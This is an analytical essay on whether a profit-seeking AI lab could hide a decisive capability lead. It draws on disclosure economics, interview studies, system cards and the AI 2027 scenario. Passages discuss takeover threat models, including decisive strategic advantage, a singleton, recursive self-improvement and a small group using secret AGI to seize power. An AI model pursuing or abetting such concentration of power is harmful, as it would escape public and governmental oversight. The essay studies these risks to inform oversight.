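# Whether a profit-seeking AI company could keep a decisive lead secret

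## What a lab can hide, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level that exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publicize most of their advances by launching products, posting scores on benchmarks (standard tests that let outsiders compare models), briefing investors before funding rounds, and showing results to researchers they would like to hire. But every lab also has work that outsiders have not yet seen, so the best public model may not be the best model that exists. The question is whether a lab could turn that hidden work into a lead too large for anyone to overtake, while still making money and without outsiders finding out.

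### From training to release

A lab first trains a new model on an enormous body of text and other data (pretraining), then shapes its behavior with further training (post-training). Once the model works well enough, the lab's own engineers and researchers begin to use it. Some models then go to a few outside partners under restrictive terms, and most are eventually sold to the public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report labs publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, describes nearly all of this for one model. Early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities, and Anthropic was worried enough to review the model's behavior for 24 hours before allowing wide staff use, the first time it had held such a review. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems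 and web browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore decided against general release and gave access only to a few organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The card came out on April 7, six weeks after staff use began.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out a similar path in three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and OpenAI accepts that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases.

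All of this takes time, and until it is done the lab has a model that its customers do not. The internal-public gap is the difference, in months or in ability, between a lab's best internal model and its best released one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually stay internal for months before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it would not release for months.

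Safety testing explains only part of the wait. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what labs would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models in-house and only a fifth expected public release. One thought a lab would train a large model and never release it, because it would cost too much to run and rivals might distill it, meaning train their own models on its outputs to copy its abilities. The lab would instead distill the model itself and sell the cheaper copies. Twenty forecasts are thin evidence of what labs will do, but this mechanism is plausible. Unlike testing, which only delays release, it would leave a permanent gap between the lab's best model and the ones it sells.

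A lab also has reason to keep a model for its own use. It can give the model access to user data, business plans and research infrastructure that it would never open to an outside customer, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives as a reason companies use their strongest systems internally. Selling a model that speeds up AI research would help the lab's competitors, and AI Frontiers argues that the incentive to withhold such models grows as they get better at research.

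The gap does not require an unreleased model either. Labs keep versions of their models without safeguards, which will do things that the public versions refuse to do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving a model more computing power when it is used can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest. A lab that ran its public model with, say, a hundred times the computing power that any customer could afford might have a real capability gain without having a secret model that someone could leak.

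Definitions of an internal model vary. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several, including Meta's, which covers models available only to Meta's staff, and a looser one that allows access for a few outside experts. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Here, an internal model is one that a lab's staff use and the public cannot. Mythos Preview in April 2026 qualifies, even though outside partners could also use it.

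### Four kinds of secret

A lab with a capability gain might keep four things secret: that the gain exists, how large it is, how the lab achieved it, and what the lab is using it for. These are easy to distinguish, but also easy to conflate when all four are simply called "secret".

Suppose that in March a lab called Northgate starts using a model internally that can do research tasks in an afternoon that used to take its engineers two weeks. In May the company announces on its blog that its next model is its best yet at programming and will go on sale after safety tests. The public now knows there has been a gain, but Northgate gives only one score, a two-point improvement on an old test that its previous model had nearly maxed out. As readers would expect, it doesn't describe the training method. It also doesn't mention that since March the model has been used mostly to design its successor.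 Every sentence on the blog is true, but a sensible reader would take the model for a routine upgrade.

How much rivals could learn depends on which of these facts gets out. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose more about internal models, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Details of a model's family, or of how a lab divides its computing power, could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. Learning that a lab had shifted a lot of computing power toward internal work could push them to speed up their own automated research. A full account of how a lab uses its internal models could reveal which stages of training they are used in, or suggest uses nobody else had thought of.

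The proposed remedy is mostly to give the public less precise information. Labs would publish information on model families after a delay, report normalized figures instead of raw ones, and keep the detail for auditors and regulators. This seems reasonable for a lab that wants oversight without revealing its commercial secrets. But a lab with worse motives could use the same practices to look open while disclosing very little.

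In practice, labs have volunteered more than Northgate does. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's benchmark results and the date staff began using it, and Charnock and colleagues note that it also reported a fourfold average rise in staff productivity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 1, 2026, disclosed that Astra, a model the company was preparing for release, had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That revealed the model's existence and something about its size. Labs have disclosed less about their training methods. Anthropic says little about Mythos Preview's training data beyond calling it a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. These cases cannot show how much labs withhold overall, because they exclude gains that nobody announced.

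A lab can also tell some people and not others. Government organizations and other outside groups tested Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out terms on which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. A California statute, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not specify what a developer must disclose about the models themselves.

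A lab that honors these arrangements would therefore struggle to hide a very large gain from everyone. But the few assessors and officials who knew about it would have promised confidentiality, so the lab could still keep its lead secret from rivals, customers and shareholders, which for most purposes is the kind of secrecy that would be profitable.

### What makes a lead decisive

The idea of a decisive lead goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers what would happen if one AI project pulled far ahead of all the others. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages great enough for a project to achieve complete domination of the world. Such a project could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Here a decisive lead means a smaller advantage, one large enough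 that its owner could keep rivals from catching up. It might be limited to the AI industry, though it could plausibly grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes many years, several projects will probably get there close together. If it takes days or weeks, a head start of a few months may be enough for a decisive lead. The usual reason for expecting a fast transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so the leading project also moves faster.

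Secrecy can help a leading lab widen its lead by delaying its rivals' response. In a made-up example, suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rival when its internal model doubles the pace of its research. A year later, the leader has made two years of progress and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown to eighteen months. If the rival instead learns of the gain after three months and immediately matches the new pace, the gap stops growing at nine months. The doubling is an assumption, and a real rival would probably take longer to match it. Even so, secrecy is worth most while the lead is still small enough to lose, since a lab already out of reach could announce its lead and lose little.

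Rivals and governments can respond to a lab's lead only if they know about it. Rivals could move computing power into their own automated research, try to hire the people responsible for the lead, or distill the model if they could get at its outputs. A government could inspect the lab, restrict it, or fund a competitor. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR in January 2025, applies the same reasoning to the public. In its example, people who know that an image generator without safeguards can produce a photorealistic picture of anything can learn to distrust pictures, while people who don't know may be fooled.

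METR also grants, in a footnote, that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft, since thieves are less likely to go after something they have not heard of. This makes a lab's silence harder to interpret, because a company protecting its model from foreign spies and a company hiding a decisive lead would, for a while, behave in much the same way.

### Owners, customers and staff

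By December 2026 most of the companies in a position to build a decisive lead were publicly traded. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had been listed on US exchanges for years. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, joined them in June (Parekh 2026, *AI*, a newsletter reading of Anthropic's prospectus). On June 1 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It filed openly in late October and began trading on November 19 (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). OpenAI is still private, but it has also filed a confidential draft, and Parekh puts its offering in 2027. OpenAI announced the filing in June, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)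 quotes its reason: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing". Figures from Anthropic's confidential draft did leak, weeks before the open filing. What securities law requires a listed company to reveal about its models is a separate question.

A frontier lab, whether or not it is publicly traded, depends on investors and customers who would like to know how good its models are. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, most of it in the first half of that year, according to Parekh's reading of the prospectus. Its customers paid it $11.6 billion in the second quarter. The company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it would struggle without either group.

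The last group is the researchers, who are few and have other offers. A lab that wanted real secrecy would have to ask them to work under conditions many dislike. AI Frontiers warns that measures such as fully isolated networks could slow work and put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

Observers draw different conclusions from this dependence. Some think commercial pressure forces disclosure, because a lab that does not show what it has will lose its funding, customers or staff to one that does. Others think a lab could hide a decisive lead by showing enough to keep funders, customers and staff content and using the rest in-house. More skeptical observers think labs exaggerate, stage and mistime their announcements so often that outsiders could not infer a lead from them even if the labs never stopped making them.

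## The view that a commercial lab cannot stay quiet

People who think a commercial lab could not keep a decisive lead secret argue that it needs investors, customers and researchers, who all want proof before they commit. The lab can swear any one person to secrecy, but it has to persuade many people, and secrets shared that widely tend to get out.

If each person who sees proof of the company's lead has a 1% chance of passing it on, a secret shared with ten people has about a 90% chance of holding, and one shared with 200 people has about a 13% chance. This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which real leaks are not, and a lab could choose its 200 people carefully. Still, a lab raising tens of billions of dollars has to convince more than ten people.

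Financial pressure was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting public release in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), appearing in 10 of the 25 transcripts. A startup founder argued that people overrate the chance of secrecy because they are thinking about superintelligence, while the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue to do it. But 12 transcripts contained the opposite argument, that release would help competitors, and these counts don't show which pressure is stronger.

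### Why silence looks like bad news

The theoretical case rests on a result economists call unraveling. If sellers can prove how good their product is, buyers treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller with good news reveals it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may not lie, but may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who is told nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller knows that buyers will assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, and so discloses the true number.

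The same thing happens with companies. Suppose their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own value and can prove it for free, while investors know only the spread. If every company stayed quiet, investors would pay the average, 50, for any of them. A company worth 80 would lose 30, so it publishes its proof, as does every other company worth more than 50. The silent companies are now all worth between 0 and 50, so investors will pay only 25 for one. Companies worth between 25 and 50 then publish too. The price falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and by the seventh step it is below 1. In the end, only a company worth nothing has no reason to publish. These steps don't have to happen in real time, since investors and managers who can follow the reasoning will go straight to the end.

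Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion without the step-by-step argument. In his model, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Because he can always disclose everything, he never accepts a lower price than full disclosure would bring, so buyers never undervalue a product. Buyers who understand the salesman's motives are also right on average, which means they cannot overvalue any product either. Every product therefore sells as though the salesman had told them everything relevant.

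Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favorable ones. This fairly describes a model launch, where nobody will read two hundred benchmark scores and the lab picks the ones that make it look good. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to spot a decisive lead, because weak results are the most likely to stay hidden.

The argument also holds without competitors. Grossman regards disclosure as fairly obvious when sellers can freely enter a market, since the good ones will want to stand out from the bad. More surprisingly, a monopolist discloses too. A lab with a decisive lead could come close to being a monopolist, but if it still had to sell something to skeptical buyers, having no rivals would not reduce what it lost by staying silent.

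All of this depends on three assumptions: proof is credible, revealing it is free, and investors know that the company has something to reveal.

Some claims are much more credible than others. In Grossman's examples, anyone with a scale can check a diamond's weight, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it is unclear what "best" means. AI labs make both kinds of claim. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they have little way to check a claim like "our most capable model yet". Grossman shows that when buyers cannot check quality directly, a warranty can replace proof, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty of hiding something. A lab could similarly charge only for tasks that its model completes, though customers would have to use the model first.

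If revealing has a cost, some companies stay quiet. Suppose a company must pay 10 for an audit to prove its value. Companies worth less than 20 then stay silent, and investors pay 10 for them. A company worth exactly 20 would also have 10 left after paying for the audit, so it gains nothing by proving its value. Companies worth more than 20 still speak. A lab's larger worry is proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when rivals or governments act on what it reveals, and this loss could be greatest for the best news.

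Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which he admits is extreme. Suppose instead that half the companies have no proof to offer, whatever they are worth, and that investors cannot tell which half. Investors then value a silent company at about 41. A company worth 30 that has proof can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has none, but a company worth 90 that has proof still gains by producing it.

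An audit fee or doubt about which companies have proof would mostly help weaker companies stay quiet. A lab with a decisive lead would be among the strongest companies, so it would lose the most if investors mistook it for an average one. I think this is a considerable point in the view's favor, but it holds only if the owner cares what investors currently think. A company that is not raising money, selling shares or looking for customers does not need to correct them.

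### The trouble with selling a secret

A lead is harder to prove when it consists of knowledge, such as a better training method. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a "fundamental paradox": a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. If a lab found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power, an investor would have no reason to believe the bare claim, and a potential partner who saw enough of the method to be convinced could use it without making a deal. Arrow suggests that a buyer who cannot inspect the information may rely on what similar information has been worth in the past, but that price is far too low for a real breakthrough.

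Arrow also thinks that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and that staff take more of it when they change employers. Without legal protection, owners can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information themselves, which they may not be able to do as well as others could. A frontier-lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed made nearly the same point about AI, saying that labs know much less about other fields than the people already working in them and so have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world.

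A lab can partly avoid the paradox by letting an investor test a model without explaining how it works. This keeps the method secret, but the investor still learns that the gain exists and roughly how large it is, which a lab hiding a decisive lead would also want to conceal.

Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, model a company in a research race that knows something valuable and can convince outsiders of this only through signals that also help its competitors. An earlier abstract, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), in *Innovation and Communication*, sets out the financial side. The company needs to issue new shares, and if investors do not know how good its prospects are, it must sell those shares for less than they are worth. So it reveals part of what it knows. Investors infer the company's prospects from this disclosure and pay more for the shares, but rivals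 use it to improve their own chances of winning the race.

Whether a lab's owners gain from secrecy depends on how much investors undervalue the lab, how much money it needs to raise, and how much disclosure would help its rivals. Suppose a hypothetical lab is worth $200 billion, but investors who don't know about its latest model think it is worth $100 billion. If it raises the $20 billion it needs without disclosing the model, the new investors get a sixth of a company now worth $220 billion. The original owners' share is worth about $183 billion, so silence has cost them $17 billion. If disclosure would convince investors completely but help rivals enough to reduce the lab's value by $10 billion, the owners would be left with $190 billion and should disclose. If it would reduce the lab's value by $30 billion, they would be left with $170 billion and should keep quiet. If the lab needed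 only $5 billion, silence would cost the owners about $5 billion, so they should keep quiet even if disclosure would reduce the lab's value by only $10 billion.

The model only partly supports the view that secrecy is impossible. It explains why a lab short of cash would reveal something, but a lab that needs little money, or has a great deal to lose to rivals, may rationally reveal almost nothing.

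There is some evidence that real companies behave this way. Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim (2024), in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*, studied US companies that lost a financial analyst covering them when brokerage firms merged or closed. Investors then had less information about those companies, for reasons unrelated to the companies' research. Across 43 such events between 2000 and 2010, the 760 affected companies increased their scientific publications by 10.5% to 12.6% relative to similar companies that had not lost an analyst. The researchers found no matching change in research spending or patenting, which suggests that the companies were publishing more of what they had rather than discovering more.

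The increase was as high as 23.5% among companies short of finance, and statistically insignificant among the rest. It was up to 23% where proprietary costs were low, and again insignificant where they were high. A frontier lab needs a huge amount of capital but also has secrets that rivals badly want. The study supports the trade-off between raising capital and protecting secrets, but it doesn't show which would matter more to such a company.

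The University of Maryland's *Do Innovative Firms Communicate More* reports that companies issued more voluntary forecasts after receiving patents, and concludes that the benefits of speaking outweighed the drawbacks on average. This is weaker support than it looks, because a patent has already made the invention public and protects it from copying, so the company risks less by talking. A lab's unpatented training methods have no such protection.

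### Rivals who might announce first

Competition also limits how long a lab can keep an advance secret. A rival may make the same advance and announce it first, in which case the lab loses both the secret and the credit.

Delaying a release is also expensive. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab that withheld its best models altogether would probably "demolish" its revenue from selling model access to other companies, but that hoarding might be profitable if the lab used those models to build better products of its own.

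The public lead can change hands several times a year while one lab stays ahead internally, because public rankings cover only models that outsiders can see. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) recounts how Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's, how Anthropic then pulled ahead in sales to businesses, and how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the top group on key benchmarks soon after its release in April 2026. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describes "constant leapfrogging" between labs. But when GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for about two months.

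How long a secret lasts depends on how close the rivals are. If one rival has a 10% chance each month of matching the gain and announcing it, a lab has about a 53% chance of keeping its secret for six months. With three such rivals, the chance is about 15%. Evenly matched labs might all prefer that nobody sold their best models, but any of them could start selling and take the others' customers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that having several projects gives each a reason to develop quickly, before the others do. But a lab can develop quickly and still keep its results secret, so this supports the case for short secrets only if faster development also leads to earlier release.

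Some participants in online discussions doubt that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors at a runaway pace, could happen in secret. They expect any sudden gain to come from one of the largest labs, in a crowded field where somewhat weaker models are cheap and good enough for much of the work. They also think the record so far favors companies that build in public. Cheap models reduce what a lab could earn from a hidden edge, but they also reduce what the lab gives up by not selling it. A few of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it tried, because of staff moves, espionage and parallel discovery.

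The argument from competition is weakest for a decisive lead. The 10% in the calculation above is a guess about rivals who are close behind. If three rivals each had a 1% chance per month of catching up, the lab would still have about an 83% chance of keeping its secret for six months. Competition can explain why small leads become public quickly, but the argument that a large one would too has to rest on the lab's need for money, customers and staff.

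### What the view predicts

If commercial pressure forces disclosure, the public should learn of a much better model soon after a lab's staff start using it. The date of disclosure matters more than the date of sale, because a long wait before release is not evidence of secrecy if the lab has already announced the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Disclosures should also cluster around funding rounds, especially just before large ones, when a low valuation costs the owners most. Labs that depend on outside investors should disclose their advances sooner than labs with a rich parent company. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that a lab inside a larger technology company might find it easier to keep its models internal. On this view, Google DeepMind should be able to stay quiet for longer than OpenAI because it can draw on Alphabet's profits.

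On this view, disclosures should also cluster around rivals' launches, but this is harder to test than it sounds. If the leading labs make twelve major launches a year between them, the periods from a week before each launch to a week after it cover up to 180 days. Nearly half of all disclosures could then fall close to a rival's launch by chance. To support the view, well over half would have to do so. Evidence that labs had brought disclosures forward after learning of a rival's plans would be stronger.

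Clusters of this kind would not rule out a hidden lead, because a lab might release a little before each funding round and still conceal most of what it had. A better test is whether the delay before disclosure grows as models become more useful for AI research. If commercial pressure dominates, the delay should stay short even then, since a better model gives the lab more to show investors and customers. Longer delays for the models that most help labs with their own research would count against this view.

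## The view that a lab could hide a decisive lead

People who think a lab could hide a decisive lead mostly accept that labs publicize their advances today because they need money, customers and staff, but they expect those needs to weaken once AI systems do most of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, argues that a lab could keep an intelligence explosion secret for the few months it might last, and would have good reasons to try. But it rates this as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

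In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a lab that trained artificial general intelligence (AGI) would, by default, guard the fact closely for some months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the lab's leaders to try to prolong the secrecy while the system built its own successors. He thinks this would probably end in catastrophe, because a few dozen people would have to judge whether the systems were safe, and if they were, a similarly small group could use them to seize power. He wants labs to publish their internal models' scores and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test those models.

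### Why a lab might keep quiet

A lab's best use of a very capable model may be to build the next one. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, and a lab whose model could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that revenue from selling access could soon look small compared with this gain. Even a critic of Kokotajlo's forecasts thinks a company like Google would be much more likely to use a vastly improved model internally than to sell it to the public (*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*).

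Selling the model would also help the lab's rivals. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post that favors quick release, concedes that this is plausibly the biggest drawback. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If that works, labs will have less reason to withhold their best models.

These are reasons to withhold a model, which a lab can do openly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Hiding the model's existence only makes sense if the news itself would do damage, perhaps by making rivals race harder. Stix and colleagues suggest that labs might stop sharing information about their best systems partly to make the race less intense. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would speed rivals up, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. Some commenters reply that the news would still point rivals toward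 the right research and help them raise money. If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy would help a lab less than its leaders might think, though they could still choose it out of fear.

The other worry is that a public panic about jobs or catastrophe could lead a government to slow, shut down or nationalize the lab. Kokotajlo compares the lab's secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI too.

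Kokotajlo and the forum post differ on what a lab would tell its own government. The post suggests that a lab might hide its progress to avoid coming under government control. Kokotajlo thinks the lab's leaders would tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. He therefore has in mind a secret kept from the public and Congress but known to both the president and Chinese intelligence. Such a secret would protect the lead much less if the most dangerous rival were a Chinese lab.

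### Fewer people and cheaper secrets

According to the forum post, the argument that too many people would know the secret assumes a human workforce. If AI systems did the work of engineers and junior researchers, a very small team could direct thousands of them.

Suppose, as before, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking. Cutting the number from 200 to 40 raises the chance of keeping the secret from 13% to about 67%. But according to the post, people are more likely to speak out about something momentous. If each of the 40 had a 3% chance of leaking, the chance of keeping the secret would be only about 30%. One reviewer of the post also doubted that labs could reorganize so quickly, given their inertia and their respect for what employees want.

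The post predicts that founders who like building in public will change their minds under pressure, and that hiring will matter less as AI takes over more of the work. Its author finds fundraising harder to predict. The post's main guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, but its full range of $70 million to $2 trillion is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Private companies have funded projects on this scale, such as the $54 billion Gorgon natural gas project, but the companies behind Gorgon knew what they were paying for. Anthropic has raised more than Gorgon cost, but its investors could see it selling its models to any paying customer.

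According to the post, a lab hiding its best models could keep selling its older or weaker ones, which might cost much less to run and need less protection from thieves. It could also make money by using its best models in-house, or by giving a few very profitable industries limited access to them. This seems a good answer for a lab that already has a large business, but a start-up with nothing else to sell would need investors to trust it much more.

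Kokotajlo and the post both concede that the plan could fail if the most capable models have to learn from millions of interactions with customers. In that case, a lab would have to release something close to its best model to the public.

### How the secret fares in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month what might happen if a lab kept a decisive lead secret. It follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

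In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research into better algorithms. The company cites the model's dangers as a reason not to release it, but mainly wants to use it for research. Only the team involved, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know Agent-2's full capabilities. China steals the model in February. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as external release, so the institute doesn't learn about Agent-2.

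In July, rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it uses internally. In September it builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The public learns of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

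In the scenario, OpenBrain's secrets don't last long. Competition and staff end them, much as people who doubt that labs can stay quiet would expect. But by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so even a month of secrecy covers about four years of progress at the old pace. The scenario isn't independent support for Kokotajlo's argument, because he helped write it. It does show that a secret would not have to last long to matter if AI speeds up research as much as it does in the scenario.

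### When the best news stays hidden

The main reason unraveling could fail is proprietary cost, the harm that rivals or governments could do with what a lab reveals. In the earlier example of an audit fee, only the weaker companies stayed silent. The standard model of such costs is Robert Verrecchia's, from 1983. As Zhu's slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, summarize it, a manager decides whether to publish or withhold information according to its effect on the market price. Suppose that firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that revealing its value costs any firm *c*, and that firms worth more than some threshold *t* reveal. Investors know that a silent firm is worth between 0 and *t*, so they pay *t*/2 for it. A firm worth exactly *t* must do equally well either way:

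*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If revealing costs 0.3, firms worth less than 0.6 stay silent. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm gains by revealing. At any lower cost, the best firms always reveal, so a fixed cost would not hide a decisive lead unless it were very large.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's further result that a firm loses more by withholding information when that information is more precise, and that its threshold for disclosure is then lower. Zhu adds that proprietary costs could fall over time, which might explain why firms delay news instead of withholding it permanently. A lab might similarly stay quiet about a training method until its rivals had found it too.

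A lab's disclosure costs are unlikely to be fixed, however. Revealing a slightly better model gives rivals little to act on, while revealing a decisive lead could bring an all-out race or a government takeover. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) note that economists have traditionally modeled a firm's private information and its cost of disclosure separately. They study firms for which the two rise together.

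A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this could change the outcome. Suppose a lab may be ordinary, strong or decisively ahead, and investors know only the odds of each. The lab can prove which it is, but proving a decisive lead is very costly.

| Kind of lab | Probability | Value | Cost of revealing | Left if it reveals | Price if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 42 |
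| Strong | 0.38 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 42 |
| Decisive | 0.02 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 42 |

If ordinary and decisive labs stay silent, investors will pay (0.60 × 40 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.62, or about 42, for a silent lab. The strong lab reveals because doing so leaves it with 55, while the other two stay silent because revealing would leave them with only 35. Investors reason correctly but still pay the same for the best lab as for the worst. A silent lab has only about a 3% chance of being decisive, so silence alone would hardly alarm anyone.

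The result depends most on the assumption that revealing its lead costs the decisive lab 65. If it cost less than about 58, the lab would do better to reveal. The result also requires decisive labs to be rare. If 22% of labs were decisive and 40% ordinary, investors would pay about 61 for a silent lab, and the strong lab would stay silent too. The example also assumes that owners care only about what investors will pay today. An owner who did not need to sell shares would compare keeping a lab worth 100 with keeping one worth 35, and would have an even stronger reason to stay silent.

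A real lab could do better by showing a good model and keeping back its best one than by staying silent. Suppose the decisive lab can pass for a strong one at a cost of 5. Investors would then pay 62 for any lab that looked strong, leaving the decisive lab with 57, compared with 42 if it said nothing. On these numbers, outsiders looking for a hidden lead should watch labs with impressive products at least as closely as quiet ones.

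Nobody knows whether revealing a decisive lead would cost a lab anywhere near 65% of its value. Economists who fitted Verrecchia's model to companies' earnings forecasts found positive disclosure costs at only about 20% of firms, and the median cost among those firms was about 2% of assets. But revealing a decisive lead could risk nationalization, which issuing an earnings forecast usually doesn't.

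### What other industries keep secret

Patents give companies legal protection in return for publishing how an invention works, and many companies choose not to use them. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed 1,478 research labs in US manufacturing in 1994. The labs reported that secrecy and being ahead of competitors had each been effective for just over 50% of their recent new products, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. When asked about a recent invention they had chosen not to patent, 24% of respondents said their most important reason was the information they would have to disclose.

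Secrecy was clearly the most effective protection for new processes, which outsiders have less chance to examine than products. A model that a lab uses only to build its next model is more like a process than a product, so it is the kind of thing companies find easiest to keep secret.

The preference for secrecy varies by country and has changed over time. Cohen and colleagues compared their 1994 results with a survey from 1983. Secrecy was not among the top two protections for new products in any of 33 comparable industries in 1983, but it was in 24 of them by 1994. They could not explain the change. Japanese firms surveyed at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods. In the United States, at least, the preference seems to have lasted. Most firms in Census Bureau data from 2008 to 2015 considered trade secrecy their most important protection.

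Economic theory also gives a reason to expect the biggest inventions to stay secret. In *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) model an inventor whose patent gives only limited protection, so a rival can profit from whatever it discloses. The inventor patents small inventions but relies mainly on secrecy for large ones. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out that this approach ignores the possibility that two firms make the same invention at once, in which case a patent still protects its owner but a secret may not. This omission is serious for AI because rival labs work on similar problems with similar tools.

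This evidence is mostly about hiding how an invention works. A manufacturer with a secret process normally still sells what it makes, and rivals who see its prices fall can guess that it has found an improvement. The surveys make it plausible that a lab could hide a training method, but they are much weaker evidence that it could hide the lead the method produced.

### A widening gap

If this view is right, the gap between a lab's internal and public models should widen as in-house use becomes more valuable. The gap in ability could widen even if the release delay stayed the same. Suppose a lab always releases its models six months after its staff start using them. At the old pace of research, the public is six months of progress behind. If AI makes research five times faster, the same delay leaves the public behind by what would once have been thirty months of progress. In a reply to a commenter,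 the forum post's author makes a similar point, expecting progress to look fairly smooth inside labs and to come in jumps for everyone else.

If this view is right, labs will also take longer to disclose the models that help most with AI research, and will sell cheaper or weaker versions in the meantime. Mythos Preview only partly fits this prediction. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic still had not released the model to the public four months after staff began using it. But Anthropic described it publicly after six weeks, well short of the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guesses typically pass between a new capability and its announcement.

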